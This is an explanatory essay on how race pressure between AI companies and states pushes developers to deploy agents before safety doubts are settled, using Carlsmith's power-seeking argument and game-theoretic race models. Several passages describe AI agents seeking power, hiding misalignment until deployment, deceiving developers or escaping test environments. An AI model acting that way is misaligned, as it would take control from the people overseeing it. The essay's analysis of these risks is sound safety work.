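# How competition between firms and states pushes developers to deploy AI agents before safety doubts are settled

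## The decision to deploy and its place in the power-seeking argument

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that makes and carries out plans towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies and governments want such systems for work where planning matters, such as running experiments, selling products, and pursuing military or political aims. A developer that has built an agent and doubts its safety can test it for longer, retrain it, scrap it or deploy it. A system is deployed when it gains real-world influence, whether through public release or through use inside the company that built it.

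Competition affects the decision to deploy through race pressure, the incentive to develop or deploy sooner that exists only because a rival might get there first. This pressure could push developers to deploy agents before anyone has settled whether they are safe. How much this matters depends on what an unsafe agent could do. On the gravest view, agents could permanently take control away from people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, count that view as one of two influential arguments for expecting catastrophe from AI.

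### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, engineering, hacking, persuasion, military or business strategy), that plan, and that are "strategically aware". Strategic awareness means that a system's model of the world is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.
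2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they actually meet, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and between them cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
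6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, for a total of about 5 percent that he later raised to more than 10.

Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system gaining or keeping influence in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith expects it from capable agents with faulty objectives, because money, computing power and not being switched off help with almost any objective. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players in simulated hide-and-seek learned to grab and lock blocks and ramps, although the researchers rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Philosophers disagree about how much this reasoning establishes. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results that others have offered in its support.

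Even if all of that reasoning is correct, it does not establish that a catastrophe will happen. An agent might break out of its test environment, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment, but otherwise people have to deploy it. Deployment therefore appears in three of the six premises, which concern the incentives to deploy, the unsafe systems that are attractive to deploy, and the damage that deployed systems do.

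### Why anyone would deploy such a system

A technology that is hard to make safe can still hurt few people, because people can decline to use it. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed up, people would not fly. A cleaning robot that killed the cat would not sell. Failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who releases something truly dangerous could also be harmed by it.

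So he does not expect developers to deliberately deploy an agent that plainly misbehaves. He worries about one that does valuable work and behaves well in testing but would seek power in some situation the tests left out. Developers may find such an agent much easier to build than a safe one, because they select systems for good measured behaviour and neither directly control nor deeply understand the objectives behind it. After release, the agent may face conditions that differ from those in the laboratory and gain new knowledge or abilities. An agent with long-term goals would also have a reason to behave well until release, because deployment gives it more room to pursue them.

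### How a developer weighs the decision

To see how such a release could happen, Carlsmith supposes that the system is misaligned and that the people in charge may not know it. Their choice then depends on how likely they think the system is to be safe, and on what they stand to gain or lose in either case.

Developers' estimate of an agent's safety may be wrong because they didn't look hard enough for problems or lacked good enough tests. They may also misjudge the conditions the agent will meet, be deceived by the agent, or have little experience of safety failures.

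If the system is safe, deploying it brings profit, power (for the decision-makers, their company or their country), progress on social problems, prestige and the excitement of discovery. Carlsmith adds two benefits that depend on having a rival. One is keeping up with a competitor, though he notes that the need to do so may be only perceived. The other is stopping somebody else from deploying a comparable system first. A misaligned system can also bring some of these benefits, at least for a while, and its owners may expect to contain any trouble. They have to weigh the benefits against possible lost sales, lawsuits, action by regulators, damage to their reputation, and danger to themselves and their families, as well as whatever concern they have for everyone else.

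Carlsmith's diagram of the decision weights the benefits and costs in each case by the probability of that case, adds them up and compares the total with the alternatives. He calls it a toy model and puts no figures in it. Written as a formula, it comes to roughly this:

value of deploying now = p × B + (1 − p) × (b − c)

Here p is the developer's probability that the system is safe, B is the benefit if it is safe, b is the benefit even if it is unsafe, and c is the loss the developer would suffer from misalignment.

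With the illustrative values p = 0.9, B = 10, b = 4 and c = 50, deploying now is worth 9 − 4.6 = 4.4. If a few more months of testing would reveal any misalignment for certain, but the delay would cut the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The developer therefore waits, and scraps the system in the one case in ten where testing reveals misalignment.

### Usefulness, externalities and race pressure

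Discussions of AI races often run together three reasons why a developer might deploy too early. The formula helps to keep them apart.

A system's usefulness can push a developer to deploy it even without competitors. If the only alternative were to scrap the system, the developer above would deploy once p passed about 82 percent, or about 53 percent if B rose from 10 to 40. Carlsmith illustrates this temptation with genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, whom scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and cancer cures, though they have no particular wish to help and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic broke out, people would find it very hard not to use them. Even a scientist who owned the only such chimpanzees in the world would feel that temptation. Carlsmith's further examples,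 of people who lose elections or fall behind military competitors because they refused the chimpanzees' help, involve race pressure.

An externality is a harm that an actor's choice causes to others and that the actor leaves out of its own calculation. In the formula, c covers only what the developer suffers. If misalignment would do 500 of harm to the whole world, including 50 to the developer, then deploying is worth 4.4 to the developer and −40.6 to everyone together (counting the benefits as the same for both). A monopolist choosing between deploying and scrapping the system would deploy. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. But he notes that emitters suffer little and late, whereas a catastrophic AI failure could reach the people responsible for it at once. That ought to deter them, but it does so less when each deployment adds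 only slightly to the danger, and small risks from many developers can still add up to a large one. More developers also make it more likely that at least one is overconfident or does not much care.

Race pressure is the amount by which competition lowers the value of waiting. Suppose a rival will launch during the extra months of testing, cutting the benefit of a late launch from 8 to 4. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, down from 7.2, so the race pressure is also 3.6. Because deploying now is worth 4.4, the developer deploys, even though it is no more confident in the system than before and a failure would hurt it just as much.

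The remedies differ accordingly. A liability rule that raised c from 50 to 60 would lower the value of deploying to 3.4, and the developer would wait even with a close rival. An agreement under which the rival also waits would restore the value of waiting to 7.2, but it would not restrain a monopolist who disregards harm to others.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, describes how externalities and competition can together produce a race to the bottom, in which each rival cuts back on safety because the others have done so or may do so. Carlsmith thinks this could happen with AI but does not assume it will. He points out that drug companies also gain by being first but have not generally raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have kept minimum safety standards fairly high.

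### Two kinds of race

The developer in the example took its rival's launch as given. In reality the rival is making the same calculation, and each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists, who study such choices, look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two researchers in early 1950 had a pair of colleagues play a game with such an equilibrium a hundred times in a row, to see whether players would learn to reach it.

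In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates this with a nuclear arms race. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1. If only one state builds them, it can take 2 from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

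| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B by the same reasoning, so both get −1 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Promises to hold back do not help unless something enforces them, since each side would gain by breaking its promise.

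Suppose the technology might also escape control, a danger absent from the arms race, and that this gives both sides an expected loss of 2 whenever either one races. Subtracting 2 from every payoff outside the top left cell, where neither side races, gives a trust dilemma. Each side then prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
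|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A now does best to hold back too, getting 0 rather than −1. If B races, A still does best to race, getting −3 rather than −4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the shared loss were 10, any chance above 10% would be enough.

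Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be a trust dilemma of this kind, because the race would threaten the survival of both states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also treat loss of control as a harm to both the developer and its rival, and they allow that harm to exceed the gain from winning.

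Both of these works are about states. People also describe companies as racing, but the stakes for companies are different. A company that comes second may lose customers and investors and eventually go out of business, but it has courts and regulators above it. A state may fear for its independence if it falls behind. Katzke and Futerman model states as putting their own survival first, so being at an adversary's mercy ranks alongside human extinction as a worst case. A state therefore has more to fear from defeat than any company does. But it also has more reason to treat a disaster as its own loss, since the victims would include its citizens, while a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

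That limit can change which game a company is in. Suppose a company would bear only 0.5 of the shared loss of 2 in the second table. Racing against a restrained rival then gives it a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by holding back, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma again. Two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over the same technology that puts their governments in a trust dilemma, unless their directors fear for their own lives as well as for their company's finances.

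## What waiting costs when a rival is close

In the earlier example, the developer had a perfect test and knew its rival would launch. In practice, extra testing makes a failure less likely but seldom rules it out, and the developer doesn't know whether a rival will be ready in the meantime.

### The waiting inequality

Suppose that a system has a chance p1 of failing if the developer deploys it now, and a smaller chance p2 if the developer tests it for longer first. Success brings the developer V, and failure costs it L. Waiting also brings a chance h that a rival overtakes the developer, which then loses F. The two options are worth:

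deploying now = (1 − p1) × V − p1 × L

waiting = (1 − p2) × V − p2 × L − h × F

Taking the first line from the second leaves (p1 − p2)(V + L) − hF. Waiting therefore pays if

(p1 − p2)(V + L) > hF

The left-hand side is the value of the extra testing. It contains both V and L because every failure that testing prevents spares the developer a loss and gives it a success. The right-hand side is the race pressure, which is zero without a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists other drawbacks of being careful, such as the expense of testing and the speed limit a self-driving car might need. A monopolist would face those too, so the inequality leaves them out.

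In an invented example, testing would cut the chance of failure from 10% to 4%, V and L are both 100, and F is 60, so a developer that comes second keeps 40 of the 100 it hoped for. Testing is worth 0.06 × 200 = 12. If the rival has a 5% chance of overtaking, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 60 = 3, and the developer waits. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 18, and the developer deploys. The expected loss equals the value of testing when the chance is 20%. Two developers with the same system and the same doubts about it could therefore make opposite decisions only because one has a closer rival.

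If we replace the developer's own loss with a loss to society of 10,000, testing is worth 0.06 × 10,100 = 606, about ten times what the developer would lose if the rival were certain to overtake it. Much of F is also not a loss to society, because the customers one company loses go to another. On these numbers, the public would want the test no matter how close the rival was, at least if the rival's own system was harmless.

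Developers also choose how long to test. Suppose that each month of testing halves the remaining chance of failure, starting from 10%.

| Month of testing | Chance of failure afterwards | Worth of that month to the developer | Worth of that month to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 | 505 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5 | 253 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 2.5 | 126 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.25 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.08% | 0.16 | 8 |
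| 8 | 0.04% | 0.08 | 4 |

If every month of delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being overtaken, the developer's expected loss from waiting is 6 a month. The developer stops testing after one month and deploys with a 5% chance of failure. With a slower rival that gains only 2 points a month, the expected loss is 1.2 a month and the developer tests for four months. Someone who counted the whole social loss would test for seven months even with the faster rival. A race may therefore shorten testing a great deal without any company skipping it, and companies are least likely to cut the most valuable month of testing.

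### What a developer loses by coming second

F is large if there is a first-mover advantage, meaning that whoever deploys first makes a lasting gain that later entrants cannot fully make up. Askell and colleagues describe how this works in technology markets generally. A company that can patent its invention or keep it secret goes on selling the better product, and its customers find it harder and harder to switch. It can also get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do.

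For developers of AI agents, much of the cost of waiting is lost money for computing power. A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it, so having more customers lowers the training cost per customer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year and credit coding and agentic work for its rise. OpenAI is under more strain. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI expected to burn through $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to reach a $20 billion fundraising target. If a company in that position launches late, it could lose both sales and the investors who would have paid for its next model.

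Users may also be hard to win back. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user has closed the chat, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. Dots and Meta's rival agent Muse can get into a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. Someone who has set all this up has a reason to stay, although a competitor's agent can connect to the same emails and calendar. A user who switches mainly loses the context that the old agent has built up, such as half-finished jobs and a record of preferences. How much that context is worth depends partly on whether the user can export it.

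Releasing an agent also produces data about which tasks go wrong. OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month and told reporters that working with them had made the product more reliable. A limited release can reduce the chance of failure at the wide release while giving rivals little advantage, so the choice between deploying and waiting is less stark than the inequality suggests. It helps with fixable faults that appear in ordinary use, but much less with the system that worries Carlsmith, which behaves well until it meets a situation that the early users never produced.

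A lead could also grow if a company's models speed up its research on the next ones. Carlsmith lists such feedback among the ways AI capabilities might escalate, though he notes that it can also fade. A company that wants only this benefit can use the model for its own research without releasing it, so it loses less by delaying a public launch. But internal use can be deployment too, and a misaligned system used this way would be helping to build its successors.

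F also depends on what a company can sell while it waits. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots on its existing GPT-6 Astra model less than a day after delaying the newer GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A company that can do this gives up only the difference between the new model and the old one, while a start-up whose first product is in doubt has nothing else to sell.

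### When coming second could cost everything

Askell and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the most extreme lead, one "sufficient to enable" a developer "to achieve complete world domination". A developer that believes it could gain such an advantage has a far larger F, but also a far larger V, since a failure would lose it that same advantage.

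Suppose that V and F are both 10,000 and L is still 100. Testing that cuts the chance of failure by six points is worth 606, and being overtaken costs 10,000. Waiting now pays only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 6%, compared with 20% in the ordinary market. If the developer thinks that defeat would be exactly as bad as failure, then F equals V + L, these terms cancel, and the rule becomes

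p1 − p2 > h

A developer that thinks defeat would be as bad as a catastrophe should test only if testing lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the risk of defeat. If testing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, but waiting meant a 7% chance of losing the race, the developer would deploy without testing. Warnings about the size of the catastrophe would not persuade it to wait as long as defeat seemed equally bad, but evidence that it could survive defeat might. Carlsmith thinks that some actors could knowingly accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or permanent loss of power, for instance in a military conflict or an especially bad race.

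Whether anyone could gain so large a lead depends on how AI progresses. Askell and colleagues note that if progress came in a sudden jump, the next-best system might be the equivalent of years behind. They compare this to a company today having tools for cyberattack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. Very fast progress could have a similar effect without a jump. A developer with a three-month lead would be 19% ahead on a measure of ability that doubles every year, but would score eight times as high as its rival on one that doubles every month.

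Askell and colleagues say the case for a race with a definite finish is speculative. The alternative is a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and none wins permanently. A company that falls behind in the spring can catch up by the autumn, which makes F smaller, but the pressure to hurry returns with every new model. They cite research in which perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader, which has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead widens. On that account, the pressure is greatest while the leading companies are close together.

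### Followers, copies and the length of leads

Coming second can be an advantage. A later entrant can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Their own analysis examines the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they do not claim that AI companies have such an advantage.

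In AI, a follower can catch up cheaply by hiring the leader's staff, imitating its product or training a model on the outputs of the leader's model. Some followers then release the resulting model as open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The best closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones do. Mozilla also found that the best open model was three points behind the leader on a general index, at 60% of the price, and that the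 gap reopens with every round of releases.

The lag of open-weight models varies by ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The leading companies are closer to each other. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was nearer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February.

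These comparisons cover only released models, and a company may be further ahead with a model it has not released. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against judging every generation of models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Still, estimates made in different ways put the usual lead over open-weight models at between three and seven months.

Leads this short affect the inequality in two ways. They raise h, because a company that spends three months on extra tests may well find that a rival has caught up. They also reduce what the company stands to lose, because rivals will soon catch up with whoever gets ahead.

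Suppose that a new kind of agent earns 10 a month for four months after the first launch, whoever makes it, and that cheap copies then wipe out the profit. V is therefore 40. A developer that waits three months while a rival launches has one profitable month left, so F is 30. With L still at 100 and testing still worth six points, waiting is worth 0.06 × 140 = 8.4. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of being overtaken is below 28%, compared with 20% when leads lasted longer. Fast copying therefore favours waiting, but only modestly, because a developer that is overtaken still loses most of the smaller profit. If fast copying also raised the chance of being overtaken from 15% to 35%, the developer would switch from waiting to deploying.

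How much a company loses by waiting depends on whether it can turn a technical lead of a few months into a lasting advantage. Evidence suggests that many programmers and businesses will switch models for a better price. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March, though the comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months later. Cloutier and colleagues also describe a fear in the industry that models will become interchangeable, with disastrous results for the leading companies' profit margins.

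### Whether early users stay

Consumers may be more loyal than programmers. Personal agents are a test of this, and so far the company that started best, Meta, was not the first with the technology. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, the product designer Polat (2026) points out that Muse's main components had existed for over a year in other products, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Muse still went to the top of the free-app chart in the US App Store, above ChatGPT, which Polat attributes to Meta's design, marketing and advertising-based business.

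Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. These figures show that a late entrant can find users quickly, but not whether it can keep them, because a weekly count includes both returning users and people trying the product for the first time.

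OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Nine weeks is too short to tell whether people who have connected their accounts will still use Dots in two years. OpenAI's speed is consistent with a belief that early users are hard to win back, but a company would also hurry to match any popular product it could build easily.

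The cost of running Dots is a reason not to launch early. OpenAI described them as "compute-heavy", and a company that loses money on its first users gains only if enough of them stay. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, and less than two months later, in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol. Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's measure, the newer model costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks. A competitor that waited for models that cheap would have avoided a good part of the early expense.

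So the case for a large F in consumer agents rests mostly on the mechanism, which is plausible, and hardly at all on evidence that users stay. But if executives believe that the first popular agent will keep its users for years, they will feel the race pressure whether or not they are right.

### Customers have competitors too

Carlsmith observes that deployment can be gradual, with many separate decisions that each give an agent somewhat more influence. Customers make many of these decisions after launch. For example, Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and both businesses and individuals can subscribe to them. A business that uses agents has to decide which accounts they can access and how much of their work a person should check.

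The inequality also applies here, where "waiting" means that the business keeps a person in charge of approvals for another few months. Suppose that checking every action cuts the chance of a serious mistake from 2% to 0.5%, and that the business's V and L add up to 100. Checking is then worth 1.5. Now a competitor stops checking and answers its clients in minutes. If continuing to check gives the business a 10% chance of losing a contract worth 20, checking has an expected cost of 2, so the business stops too, even though it trusts the agent no more than before.

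Customers cannot easily estimate these chances. Askell and colleagues expect buyers of AI to know little about its safety, much as airline passengers cannot judge the software that helps to fly the plane. If buyers knew how safe each product was, they would avoid the unsafe ones or pay less for them, and competition would reward care. Instead, companies compete on speed and price, which buyers can easily compare. Buyers can also learn from accidents, and a business that gave an agent too much authority can take some of it back. That works for a mistaken purchase, but it does not protect against irreversible harm. Taking authority back also becomes harder once the staff who used to do the work have left.

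The users of Carlsmith's clever chimpanzees would be under the same pressure, since those who refused the animals' help would tend to lose to those who accepted it. Carlsmith supposes that the chimpanzees are well contained at first and have good reasons to cooperate. But even if no single user is reckless, people find more uses for the chimpanzees that put them in new circumstances, and in some of these the chimpanzees do better by taking power for themselves.

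Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees are enormously useful and that they would seize power in some circumstances, so the example is not evidence that AI agents would do so. It does illustrate why people would want to use them. A candidate in a close election has a high chance of being overtaken and would then lose everything at stake, much like a developer who fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. But the candidate's own use of the chimpanzees adds very little to the danger, and nearly all of the harm would fall on other people.

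## How rivals drive each other to take less care

In the waiting inequality, the chance h that a rival overtakes is fixed, but a rival that tests less is more likely to overtake. Working out the effect of this requires a model in which both sides choose how careful to be.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later papers extend the model.

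### A race in which care costs speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can do harm, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

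The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ = 1, the weakest possible team taking no precautions would tie with the strongest possible team taking all of them. If μ = 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: the first-mover advantage may be weak, or the disaster may threaten an economy the firm depends on.

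Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Every team then faces the same problem, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut gains it es × ε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

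es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams rises. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so its own carelessness rarely hurts it, but a small cut in safety adds as much to its chance of winning as it would with fewer rivals.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build the first advanced AI, in which a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions, and falls to zero if the winner takes all of them. Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, and skipping all precautions gains a team as much ground as the largest possible lead in capability. If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, two teams will each take half of the full precautions, and the chance of disaster is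 50%. Five such teams will each take a fifth, and the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, both take full precautions and the chance is zero.

Two teams that start at full safety (with e = 1) can drive each other to take less care. At first, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595 ≈ 0.54. Once the other team makes the same cut, the odds are even again and each expects 0.45. Either team could then raise its expected payoff to 0.48 by cutting its safety to 0.8, so the process continues. It stops at a safety level of 0.5, where each team expects 0.25 and cutting to 0.4 would lower that to 0.24. By then, each team's expected payoff has halved and its chance of winning is still 50%.

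Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest merging teams. In the example with two teams, halving enmity is enough to remove the danger, but with five teams enmity would have to fall to 0.2.

### When knowing more makes things worse

In this model, danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their rivals, though one might expect them to fear the worst and be most reckless then.

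Suppose that each team learns its own capability but not anyone else's. A weak team now knows that it will probably lose. Its precautions matter only if it wins, so giving them up costs it little. In equilibrium a team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2, so a team with capability 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.1 and a team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4. Even the strongest possible team goes no higher than 0.5, the level that both chose in ignorance. Because weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones, the scores bunch together, and a small cut in safety is enough to overtake more of the possible rivals.

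The more capable team always wins. For μ below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − (μ × n) / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

and for larger μ it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, that comes to 67%.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up would have to choose a level lower by Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.2. When μ = 1, the average gap between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

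The formulas give these chances of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Whether public knowledge of teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other values. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner, and therefore every other team, is weak. When they are public, a disaster is likely if the top two teams are close. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that two are close. Adding teams also makes it less likely that all of them are weak, so it can make a race safer if capabilities are private and matter a great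 deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Nobody has measured μ or e for a real race, so these percentages are useful for comparing cases but not for forecasting. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the advice to keep rivals ignorant has a drawback, because secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### Races in which the better team can lose

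The result about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this rule in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. A lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and how much it helps depends on a number m that they call decisiveness. If state i leads state j by k in score, then

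chance that i wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 20. The original model is the case where m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. If luck decides most of the outcome, both states take full precautions. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, races were more dangerous when states knew both sides' capabilities than when each knew only its own, but only if decisiveness (m) was above about 6. In less decisive races, knowing both capabilities was safer because states that could see they were far apart stopped cutting corners, while a state that knew only its own capability could never be sure that its rival was out of the running. At every level of decisiveness, states that knew nobody's capability, including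 their own, were at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 to its own 40. Accurate information might well have calmed the race. The case is a weak test of the model, though, because it concerns how many missiles the Americans built rather than the precautions they skipped.

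Their example for decisiveness is more relevant. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the US government spent far more on the bomb and relatively less on safety. It carried out the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The United States also entered the war during those years, so growing certainty about the physics is only one possible explanation for this shift.

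Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for something that works. Training larger AI models by known methods looks more like the first case. The worst case in their race model is a decisive race between close rivals whose scores are public. The leading AI companies are close together, and companies know a good deal about each other because anyone can test a released model. They know less about each other's unreleased models, which may matter more.

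Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, if every lab immediately published its capability findings, and not just how far it had got, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

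Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits AI agents, which several companies may deploy at about the same time. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each side bears the full burden of its own care, while the benefit depends partly on who wins. For two bitter rivals who don't know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and the highest score winning for certain, this change lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

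Carelessness also spreads when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind less than democracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

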